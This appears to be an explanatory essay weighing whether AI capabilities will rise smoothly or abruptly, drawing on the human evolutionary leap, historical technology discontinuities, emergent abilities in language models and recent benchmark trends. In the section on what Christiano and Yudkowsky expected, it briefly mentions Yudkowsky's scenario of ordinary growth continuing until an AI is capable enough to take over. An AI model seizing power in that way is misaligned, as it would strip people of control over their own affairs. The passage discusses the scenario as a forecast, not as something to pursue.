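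Ability matters even near the top. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed gifted American children since the 1970s. Those who scored in the top quarter of the top 1% at about age 13 later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter of that 1%. Yet hardly any of them achieved as much as von Neumann. Besides his ability, he had private tutors from a young age and worked when computing and game theory barely existed. Success also brings better colleagues and more freedom, which make further success easier.

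Yudkowsky illustrates an intelligence "fizzle" with a scenario he doesn't expect to happen. Engineers build an AI as capable as von Neumann, but it does much less interesting work than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made. Even millions of copies achieve only logarithmically more than one. The scenario shows how an equally capable mind could achieve much less because it arrived later.

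*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace 2015), written for AI Impacts, raises a more basic objection with the example of a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some can do hundreds of miles an hour, and others barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. An inventor whose own first car has just reached two miles an hour shouldn't expect it to catch up with the fast ones soon. Repairing a broken rocket car might take an afternoon because somebody has already designed it, but getting from the first slow car to a rocket car took about two centuries.

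People might differ in the same way. Mutations constantly damage genes that the brain needs, and natural selection slowly removes the damage. The balance between the two would leave some people cleverer than others even if the basic design were very hard to improve. The most intelligent people may simply have the fewest harmful mutations. An AI developer is in the inventor's position and has no superb design to repair. Grace allows that the range of human intelligence would be more informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

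This reply still allows for minds far better than ours. Suppose the average person has 500 slightly harmful variants that affect the brain, each occurring independently. Fewer than one person in 700 would have under 433 of them, and even that person would have most of the usual number. If the effects simply added up, a brain with none of these variants would be far more capable than any that has existed. The numbers are invented, but they show how Grace could be right about how hard it is to reach the human level even if much higher levels are possible.

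### How wide the human range is

Chess provides a measure of the range of human ability. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), Vinding uses chess to argue against an imagined scale of intelligence that puts chimpanzees at 60, a "village idiot" at 90 and Einstein at 100, and on which AI could score hundreds of points higher. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points in their games as the opponent does.

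| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Early beginner | about 300 |
| Novice | about 800 |
| Expert | 2000–2199 |
| Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever | 2882 |
| Best possible play, by one estimate | about 3600 |

A beginner's chess rating is about 2,600 points below Carlsen's, while Carlsen's is only about 700 points below perfect play. A program first beat a novice in the 1950s, but none beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match until 1997. Vinding notes that computers had become about a million times more powerful by then.

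The figures at the top of the table are less reliable than they look. Programs already score above 3600 on some computer rating lists, although those lists aren't closely tied to human ratings. Another problem is that Elo measures results, and very good chess tends to end in a draw. A far more skilled player may therefore gain few points, as a superhuman player of noughts and crosses would.

The range of human chess skill is also wide largely because of learning. A beginner who studies for a few years can gain a thousand rating points with the same brain. People who call the human range narrow usually mean that human brains differ little in design, but people with similar brains can still differ enormously in skill. Computers had to cover that whole range of skill, whatever its source, so chess does count against the prediction that AI would go quickly from novice to champion.

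How many years a crossing takes depends on how quickly the resources behind it grow. A millionfold increase in computing power is about twenty doublings. That takes forty years if computing power doubles every two years, but only ten if it doubles every six months.

Later crossings were faster. Go programs played like strong amateurs by about 2012, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In 2017 a successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and, after three days of training, won 100 games to nil against the version that had beaten Lee. The three days include only the training run, though, and not the decades it took to develop the method.

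Mathematics is a more important case because it is much broader than a game. In 2020, GPT-3 could rarely add two five-digit numbers. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and by late 2026 AI had solved famous open problems. AI went from failing at school arithmetic to solving problems that experts had tried and failed to solve in about six years. Developers increased their spending on computing enormously over the same period, so the range of human ability may still be wide when measured in effort, but the number of years matters more to anyone who has to prepare for AI.

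### Kasparov against the World

If one exceptional mind can outdo many ordinary ones, a single brilliant AI might rival a whole research community. Yudkowsky looked for evidence in a chess game that Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth master advised it. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

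Yudkowsky estimated that the voters who played chess against Kasparov had about 10¹⁸ synapses between them, against his 10¹⁴, and still lost. He thought this showed how badly human minds combine. A voter who understood a position could explain it to the others but couldn't copy that understanding into their heads. He granted that the comparison may be unfair, since most voters were too weak to contribute much analysis. The team also played far better than any of its members could have alone, so pooling their efforts helped.

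Yudkowsky later added a footnote saying that the game is substantially weaker evidence than he had thought, because Kasparov had apparently been reading the World Team's online forum and could see its analysis while the team couldn't see his. Yudkowsky's point about copying still holds, because it doesn't depend on the game. Training another grandmaster takes years, and nobody knows how to train another Kasparov, but a developer with enough chips can run thousands of copies of its best model at once.

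## Whether evolution is a fair guide to engineered AI

Natural selection and AI development both improve minds through trial and error, but natural selection favors changes that lead to more offspring, while AI developers keep changes they find useful. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that this difference may explain why human abilities increased so quickly, and that AI is likely to improve more smoothly.

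### Changing selection pressures

Christiano's argument goes as follows:

1. Chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for making technology, doing science or building up culture.
2. These abilities overlap only partly with what helps a chimpanzee leave offspring. There may therefore be simple changes that would make chimpanzees far better at them, but that selection had no reason to favour.
3. As an animal and its surroundings change, an ability that used to bring almost no benefit can start to bring a lot.
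4. Selection then favours the simple changes in quick succession, and the ability shoots up.
5. AI developers want useful systems all along, so they adopt simple changes that make AI more useful as soon as they find them.
6. No backlog of simple changes builds up, so the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly than human abilities did.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When the chief executive sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that had cared about profit from the start would never have had such a jump.

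Suppose ten simple changes would each double some ability. Developers who find one a year will see ten doublings spread over ten years. Now suppose the ability doesn't benefit an animal for 100 million years, and then selection adds one of the changes every 100,000 years. The ability again doubles ten times, but all within the last 1% of the period, so the increase looks like a vertical line on a chart of the whole period. Each change doubles the ability in both cases, so the vertical line doesn't show that any single change had an unusually large effect.

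Christiano argues that evolution never selected for human dominance of the planet, in reply to the objection that evolution always selects for fitness and humans now dominate. Traits aren't selected because they will help an animal's distant descendants. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains enormously.

Christiano's smoother path is still very fast. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so annual growth would rise from about 3% to 19%, and later to 100%. According to Astral Codex Ten, he also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

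### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered in 2021, first in a commentary on the essay and then in a long online exchange with Christiano. He disputed the assumption that an AI slightly worse than a world-changing one would change the world slightly less. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology but not 10% of our impact on the environment. He also cited Bitcoin, since nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year earlier with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.

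Yudkowsky conceded that aiming directly at general ability should change the shape of the curve at least somewhat. But he argued that if a small change to an ape brain could make it so much more general, engineers might stumble on a similar design. He also complained that Christiano had only given reasons why the human case might not apply, then assumed smooth progress as the default without deriving it from anything.

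The comparison between 95% and 10% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it measures impact today. People 100,000 years ago had essentially the whole human brain design, yet they too had less than a tenth of our present impact.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a more technical objection to Christiano's argument. It describes all possible minds as a landscape in which better minds are higher up. Evolution moves through this landscape in small steps, so a sudden rise in intelligence means that the landscape has cliffs. Someone who always takes the steepest way up is more likely to reach a cliff than someone wandering around for another reason. On this view, aiming at intelligence would make jumps *more* likely.

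A commenter on the essay replied that evolution may have moved in no particular direction for most of its history and started increasing intelligence only recently, at a rate that was fast for evolution but quite continuous. The little we can measure fits this reply. Herculano-Houzel's estimates imply that the number of neurons in hominid brains roughly tripled between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, or grew by about 0.001% per generation over about 100,000 generations. How well the neurons worked together could still have improved suddenly, but we can't tell that from fossils.

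### Whether researchers miss simple improvements

Developers who want useful AI may still miss simple improvements because nobody has thought of them. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that Christiano's argument needs a "yes" to two questions. The first is whether simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture. The second is whether humans will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AIs. Ngo puts the chance of a yes at 50% for the first and 30% for the second, which would make the chance of both 15% if the answers were independent. He says the numbers are very rough, and that writing the essay moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

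For the question about animals, he considers three reasons why no other species has anything close to language or teaching as we know them.

| Main reason other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills aren't much use without better general and social abilities | 40% | A skill could become valuable abruptly once other abilities are good enough |
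| Selection didn't directly favour the skills | 45% | Developers could avoid the delay by aiming at the skills |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without better general and social abilities | 15% | Developers might add new skills quickly once AI has the abilities they depend on |

Only the middle row supports Christiano. The main argument for it is that culture takes more than one individual. A word is useless without a listener who understands it, and the listener needs some reason to trust the speaker. But many animals help their relatives, so language could have started within families and spread from there. Ngo kept his credence fairly high because he found it plausible that a few thousand years of breeding chimpanzees for cultural skills would work.

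His doubts about AI researchers start with the field's history. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a critique of early neural networks, in 1969, much of the field dismissed the approach that now dominates it. Modern AI may also be unusually easy to misjudge. Researchers choose the general design and the training data, but an automatic training process sets the system's billions of parameters, and nobody understands most of them. An idea that works better with more computing power may produce a bigger jump if researchers find it late.

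Language models have since provided a good example of an overlooked improvement. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, but it was early 2022 before researchers at Google popularized chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that the technique beat ordinary prompting on maths word problems only in models with about 100 billion parameters. Such models had existed for over a year by then, and the technique didn't require retraining them. Ngo was therefore right that researchers miss simple changes, but they missed this one for less than two years, and it spread quickly once they found it.

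The word "all" also makes Ngo's second question very demanding. A commenter replied in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* that the target matters, not whether humans are better than evolution at hitting it. Culture brought little immediate fitness, but it is useful, and developers want usefulness. They could overlook many improvements and still avoid a long period in which a useful change brings them no benefit. A leap like the human one would require them to overlook something important for so long that finding it had a far larger effect than a few years of ordinary progress.

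### What each side expected to see

In 2021 Christiano predicted that coding assistants would be poor at first, then slightly better, and that programming would become much faster well before any takeoff. He thought AI would move gradually through the range of human ability on many tasks. He expected companies to spend enormous sums on AI, so he thought few cheap and powerful improvements would be left for someone to find by surprise.

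Yudkowsky expected more abrupt changes in AI capabilities, and much less effect on the economy beforehand. He thought regulation and habit would keep useful systems off the market, and the best prototypes would be far ahead of anything on sale. Growth might therefore stay near its usual rate until an AI was capable enough to take over. Economic statistics are a poor test of this view, since Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until the very end and Christiano also expects it in the early years. Pointing to forerunners doesn't settle much either, because Yudkowsky predicted that people would be able to find earlier systems that seemed to foreshadow whatever happened.

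AI coding progressed largely as Christiano predicted. In 2021 the two men disagreed about whether OpenAI's first Codex model was useful at all. Coding assistants then went from finishing lines to writing functions, and later to carrying out whole projects. His predictions about mathematics have been less accurate.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

Christiano's case for smooth progress also depends on how technology usually develops. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for jumps in the history of ships, bridges, explosives, chess programs and many other things. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5 years, a jump of 95 years.

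They counted jumps of more than 10 years as discontinuities and those of at least 100 years as large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke it.

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with at least one discontinuity | 20 (53%) |
| Trends with at least one large, robust discontinuity | 12 (32%) |
| Separate events that caused large, robust discontinuities | 10 |
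| Average share of a trend's progress that came from them | 14% |

The researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps, so the 32% is a loose upper limit for technology in general. The ten events were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

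Several of these jumps were large but in qualities that few people needed. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, ran at a loss for years and ended up laying cable. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that the researchers knew of was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Trends in individual product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for trends in all other measures. This fits Christiano's view that jumps are more common in qualities that people aren't mainly trying to improve.

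Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. Weight for weight, conventional explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful over about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. Governments had wanted more powerful explosives all along, so a change in goals can't explain the jump. It came from newly discovered physics, a chain reaction with a threshold, and a sudden, enormous increase in spending. Even so, AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

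The transatlantic records show how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further every year, but they couldn't break the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first to cross, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. The missile was bound to produce another jump, because it coasts for most of its flight and has to reach about 7,000 knots to get across, far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. Grace points out that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this.

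The study found no discontinuity in computer chess between 1984 and 2018, or from AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. But measuring jumps in years of progress can miss large ones in a fast-moving field. If a capability doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is an increase of about 145,000 times. A sudden hundredfold increase would equal only about four years of progress, less than the ten years the study requires for a discontinuity.

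Jumps also tended to coincide with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. A jump in AI might therefore matter less for its size than as a sign that progress had become faster.

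### Emergent abilities

Language models offer a more direct test, because developers train similar models at many sizes and can compare them. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. In another test, models judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected its architecture was the reason. Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested.

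Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of this suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an answer earns credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time has a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of completing the task. At 95% per step, the chance is 60%.

| Success on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
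|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Scores would rise steadily down the table if graders gave partial credit, but would barely change at first and then rise steeply if only fully correct answers counted. Under the stricter grading, a model in the top row would probably score zero on a test of only a hundred questions and seem to lack the ability altogether.

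Multiple-choice tests can hide progress too. A model may raise the probability it assigns to the right answer from 5% to 30%, but it earns no credit until that answer becomes its first choice.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the sudden rise became gradual. When they added more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large test collection, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two kinds of score, exact match and multiple choice. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

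Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were giving more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But this didn't let them predict the model size at which the scores would start to rise.

Later studies found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice tests during training. Performance began to improve at about the same point whether the researchers counted right answers or used continuous measures of the model's probabilities. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence. If four models of increasing size scored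 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result would not meet the threshold Schaeffer and colleagues set, although the last step looks very much like a jump.

The most informative experiment is by Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small models at each of several sizes, changing only the random starting point, and tested whether the models could add longer numbers than any they had trained on. The results fell into two clusters, because some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not. Larger models were more likely to learn it, and that likelihood mostly rose gradually, but a comparison of single training runs at different sizes could show a sudden jump from failure to success. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one.

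Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold. No model below a certain size succeeded, and a cluster of successful models appeared abruptly at three layers. Most models of that size still failed, however, and the typical model succeeded only at a considerably larger size. Developers who train one model at each size may therefore notice the ability long after it first became possible, and the size at which they notice it depends partly on luck. We are in a similar position with human evolution, which is a single run.

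Researchers now agree that a model's overall error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows. Its performance on a specific task is much harder to forecast, according to both *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). This is close to the pattern Christiano described in evolution. Training directly targets prediction error, which falls steadily, while abilities that nobody is directly training can appear suddenly. Christiano acknowledged that such jumps happen within training runs, but he didn't expect them in the field as a whole, because researchers who want an ability will start to work on it.

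Ngo worried that researchers might not be able to train directly for the abilities that matter most. They may not know how to specify broad competence as a training target, so they train on what they can measure and hope that the rest follows. GPT-3's developers trained it to predict text, and it learned to do arithmetic and translate as a side effect. If general intelligence arrives in the same way, Christiano's argument gives less reason to expect it to develop smoothly.

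### Steady measures and sudden results

AI progress has been fairly steady on broad measures. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that the best AI agents could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, succeeding half the time. The length of task they could complete at that success rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would reach eight hours by December 2026. AI systems now often finish day-long tasks, so progress has at least roughly kept up with the trend. An index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks, has also climbed without large jumps, though faster since about 2024.

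Particular achievements have been much harder to predict. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. An AI reached gold in July 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that its model had worked under the same time limits as human contestants, without tools or internet access.

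Both men had thought the result unlikely, so it favours Yudkowsky by only about two to one. Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also warned that it would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in getting machines to prove theorems. But OpenAI credited its result to general methods rather than ones designed for the olympiad. So heavy investment in general-purpose models had produced a surprise in a field that had received little investment of its own, and it is hard to rule out the same happening in other fields.

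In 2026, AI solved several famous mathematical problems within months of one another. People had worked on some of them for generations. A list of solved problems leaves out partial solutions, so some suddenness was inevitable. But steady progress can also take a problem from hopeless to solved very quickly.

Suppose a proof would take a skilled person 160 hours, and an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in any hour's worth of the work. Its chance of success is then 0.5 raised to the power of 160/*h*, where *h* is the length in hours of a task it has a 50% chance of completing. The table shows how its chance of success changes if *h* doubles every seven months.

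| Month | Length of task completed half the time | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 20 hours | 0.4% | 32% |
| 14 | 40 hours | 6% | 99.8% |
| 21 | 80 hours | 25% | over 99.9% |
| 28 | 160 hours | 50% | over 99.9% |

With a hundred attempts, the proof goes from almost impossible to almost certain in 14 months, while the underlying measure only doubles twice, at its usual rate. Real attempts aren't independent, because a hundred copies of a model may all lack the same idea. A good system can also catch some of its mistakes. The last column also requires a reliable way to pick out the successful attempt. Mathematics often has one, since a computer can check a formal proof, but a business plan or a medical treatment takes much longer to test.

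So a measure can rise steadily and still have a sudden effect. Christiano could be right that no single improvement to AI will be enormous, and Yudkowsky could still be right that the consequences will arrive abruptly. Steady trends give useful warning only to someone who knows where the threshold is. Engineers could calculate the speed a missile needed to cross an ocean, but Christiano and Yudkowsky had decades of past olympiad problems to look at and still thought gold was unlikely.

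Sudden success on one task also doesn't imply a sudden change in everything AI can do. Imagine 1,000 valuable tasks whose difficulty is spread evenly over ten doublings of AI's ability. Each task goes from impossible to routine quite quickly, but only about 100 become routine per doubling, so the total rises steadily. If 500 of the tasks depended on one missing ability, such as remembering what happened over months of work, those 500 would become possible at about the same time. As Ngo notes, people can soften even that jump by doing the parts of a job that an AI can't, whereas an animal in the wild has to do everything for itself. The human leap is therefore a better guide to AI if many valuable tasks depend on the same missing ability, and people can't easily supply it, than if AI's remaining weaknesses are many and unrelated.

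## Whether a leap like the human one could happen again

AI could gain an important ability it lacks without making anything like the human leap. Language transformed the human lineage, but a lineage can go from having no language to having some only once. If humans broke from other apes mainly through one-time gains like this, we can't infer from their history that further advances will be as large.

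### From zero to one

Vinding bases this objection on two differences between humans and chimpanzees. Humans have a symbolic language in which they can describe things as remote as the early universe, and they improve on the technology of their ancestors. Chimpanzees do neither, so Vinding calls each difference a step from zero to one. Physicists already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, and slightly better predictions would be a much smaller step than going from no physics to some. People also went from using no energy beyond what they ate to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. They could use still more, but Vinding considers that a difference of quantity.

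Vinding also disputes the idea that future AI will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees, and quotes Hanson's argument that goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. People can think abstractly, so they can understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. That may be true of general principles, but understanding those offers little protection, just as someone who knows every rule of chess still loses to a good program.

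The main problem with the zero-to-one argument is timing. Vinding accepts that both leaps unfolded gradually between the first humans and today's. People 100,000 years ago had already made both, since they had cumulative culture and probably language, yet most of the practical gap between us and chimpanzees opened later, as farming, writing and industry built on what people already had. So changes of degree can be enormous too, though these took thousands of years.

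### How far past the threshold humans are

Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better, so Yudkowsky grants that the Moon landing may exaggerate what better brains achieved. The more of it we credit to population and writing, the less we can credit to the brain. But these causes also depend on one another. He thinks that even if chimpanzees' brains were linked so that skills passed directly between them, they would probably not understand linear algebra after a million years.

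Yudkowsky's main reply to the objection that such a leap can happen only once is that humans may be closer to 1% past the communication threshold than to 99%. People can't copy skills directly or make a thousand Einsteins, but AI systems might do both. He then considers the counterargument that going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little may bring most of the benefit.

Whether a leap like the human one could happen again depends on how knowledge builds up. Suppose every generation discovers one unit of knowledge and a fixed share of the total survives into the next. The total settles at 1.01 units if 1% survives, 2 units if half does, and 100 units if 99% does. In this simple case, nearly all the benefit comes as the surviving share gets close to 100%, which favours Yudkowsky's view. But people have been writing things down for thousands of years, so much of what they know already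 survives. The larger remaining losses are in practical skill and in the decades each person spends learning what others know.

History also suggests that large gains can recur. Yudkowsky asks why, if people had already crossed a communication threshold, printing was followed by gains that seem much larger than those from speech or writing. A commenter on an essay by the AI researcher Quintin Pope makes a similar point about farming, which set off a second surge long after people had become behaviourally modern. Neither surge required a new kind of brain, which suggests that the next leap could come from changes to how AI systems keep and share knowledge, as well as from cleverer individual systems.

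Generality might be another one-time gain. Chimpanzees can't represent the number thirty-seven, but perhaps a mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. Yudkowsky finds this much less convincing, because many people try to understand linear algebra and fail. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra. Yudkowsky admits that records of growth can hardly confirm or refute a supposed one-time gain, but he finds it implausible that a species as young as ours has crossed every important threshold.

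### What animals lose when they die

Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, gives a more specific reason why the human leap might not recur. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden surge in an AI's abilities. His argument goes as follows:

1. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what they have learned disappears when they die. Only changes in their genes carry over.
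2. Brains learn much faster than genes change. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one.
3. Culture saves some of this learning. If it saves only one part in 10,000, knowledge still builds up about 100,000 times faster than it would through genes.
4. Human abilities therefore surged once culture began, without any sudden improvement in the brain.
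5. AI developers don't run billions of learning steps, delete the result and then make one small change to the design. They put most of their computing power into one large model and keep it.
6. AI therefore has no comparable store of wasted learning to release.

The calculation assumes that one update in a brain is equivalent to one step of evolution, which is a guess. Even if this guess were wrong by a factor of a thousand, culture would still be a hundred times faster than evolution.

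Developers usually start each new model from scratch. Pope argues that little is lost this way, because each generation uses several times as much computing power as the last. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used about 11% as much as the newest.

Pope's argument is weaker for what a model learns after training. An agent may now work on a problem for hours, and what it figures out doesn't automatically change its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Under another posting of the essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, one commenter asks whether very long chains of reasoning recreate the situation Pope describes. Another replies that developers can train a model on its own reasoning, whereas evolution has no access to what an animal learned. Developers can do this, but being able to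 do it doesn't mean they save most of the learning.

Unlike early humans, language models have also had a vast amount of human writing to learn from since the start. Any improvement in their ability to use it makes them more capable immediately, so there is less reason to expect a long delay followed by a surge. This is close to Christiano's objection that developers want useful systems all along.

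The same body of human knowledge could make a different kind of leap more sudden. Early humans had to build up their knowledge slowly. If an AI still lacks some ability it needs to make full use of what people know, it will already have all that knowledge when it gains the ability.

### Why the cause of the human leap is still unclear

Pope's argument requires us to know what caused the human leap. Kulveit (2023) argues in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* that we don't. Many animals pass on more than genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In some regions of a monkey's brain, about 10% of the neurons are mirror neurons, which fire both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. If passing on more knowledge was so valuable and the means existed, it is odd that animals didn't evolve to do it much sooner.

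Pope answers that these channels were already full, so they gave each generation the same fixed head start, while human culture let the amount passed on keep growing. Mirror neurons are also weak evidence of a good channel, because recognizing an action is much easier than copying it, as chimpanzees' poor scores in social learning suggest.

Kulveit's other argument is harder to answer. Human genes have been evolving alongside culture for about ten thousand generations, so children's talent for copying adults might be a result of culture and not its original cause. He points out that although chihuahuas are very different from wolves, their wild ancestors need not have been unusually loyal or harmless.

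He also imagines a world in which anyone who repeats exactly the right 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50%. An animal might be able to pass on far more than 128 bits and still not have the right ones. Finding them would bring a sudden gain without any increase in how much the animal could pass on. Language may have been a discovery of this kind. Similarly, the same telephone wires carried far more data once people connected modems to them.

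Better transmission may also not be enough. A commenter on Pope's essay guesses that meerkats with perfect transmission from parent to child would live like ordinary meerkats, only about 30% better. The value of culture depends on what individuals can discover and understand, and nobody knows whether that rose smoothly as hominid brains evolved.

Given Kulveit's uncertainty, we can't dismiss the human case on the grounds that its cause doesn't apply to AI, but as he acknowledges, we can't use it to predict a jump either. It is more useful to ask directly whether AI still lacks something that would let its knowledge build up much faster.

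### Copying and combining what models learn

AI models can already be copied exactly, an advantage people will probably never have. But developers have always been able to copy trained models, so this advantage can't arrive suddenly. Its value grows with the number of chips and the quality of the model. A thousand copies of a system that can do a day's skilled work would amount to a workforce, and would be far more useful than a thousand copies of GPT-2.

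Combining what different copies of a model have learned is harder. During training, thousands of chips process different data and pool the resulting changes in one set of weights. Once copies have been trained separately, one usually generates many examples for another to train on, so the second has to learn the skill from those examples instead of copying it directly.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes two experiments in November 2026 that tried editing weights directly. In one, Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit a much smaller model. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's score on 500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a small edit probably brought out existing abilities more than it taught the model new mathematics, but the gain was still large and sudden.

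In the other experiment, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights edit itself. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions made no edit or damaged themselves, so there may be a minimum size for this ability. But every session started from the original weights, so no gain built on an earlier one. To resemble culture, a system would need to keep each improvement and build on it.

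### Learning that lasts after training

Lasting learning could matter most when combined with copying. If a thousand copies of a model each worked for a day and pooled what they learned, every copy could start the next day with nearly three years of experience. Models already have part of this ability, since they can take notes and reread them, but tests so far show that they use it unevenly.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on sequences of related problems. In one, a system had to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels, and it scored better the fewer searches it needed. Halfway through, the researchers renamed tables and changed formats, so some of what the system had learned became wrong.

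Asawa and colleagues measured learning by comparing each system with a version of itself that started every problem afresh. If the fresh version scored 40 out of 100 and the experienced one scored 55, the experienced one had gained 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. The best system, which simply kept the whole history of its work in view, gained 25.4%. Systems with specialized memory mostly did worse, often because they held on to early mistakes or generalized from too little. The study didn't test methods that change a model's weights.

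AI models have since made quick progress at learning from practice. Epoch AI has models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game with 21 objectives. Its *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported no improvement over 30 playthroughs. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models achieved two or three more, according to its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. More capable models also took better notes.

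The game also produced a sudden jump. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its full potential. Epoch AI then banned the card, and without it several other leading models scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra. One discovery raised the score greatly, but the ability to learn from practice seems to have improved more gradually across models.

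Other researchers are trying to store new knowledge in the model's weights. A team at Georgia Tech invented news events set in the 2030s and trained models on articles and questions about those events. The business site Inc. Russia reports that Google's Gemma 3 then answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% for a leading alternative method, but that the updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong. Google researchers have proposed a "sleep" phase in which a model moves recent knowledge from short-term memory into additional weights, according to DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*. Inc. Russia also reports that a start-up called Trajectory already sells a service that retrains open models on workplace feedback.

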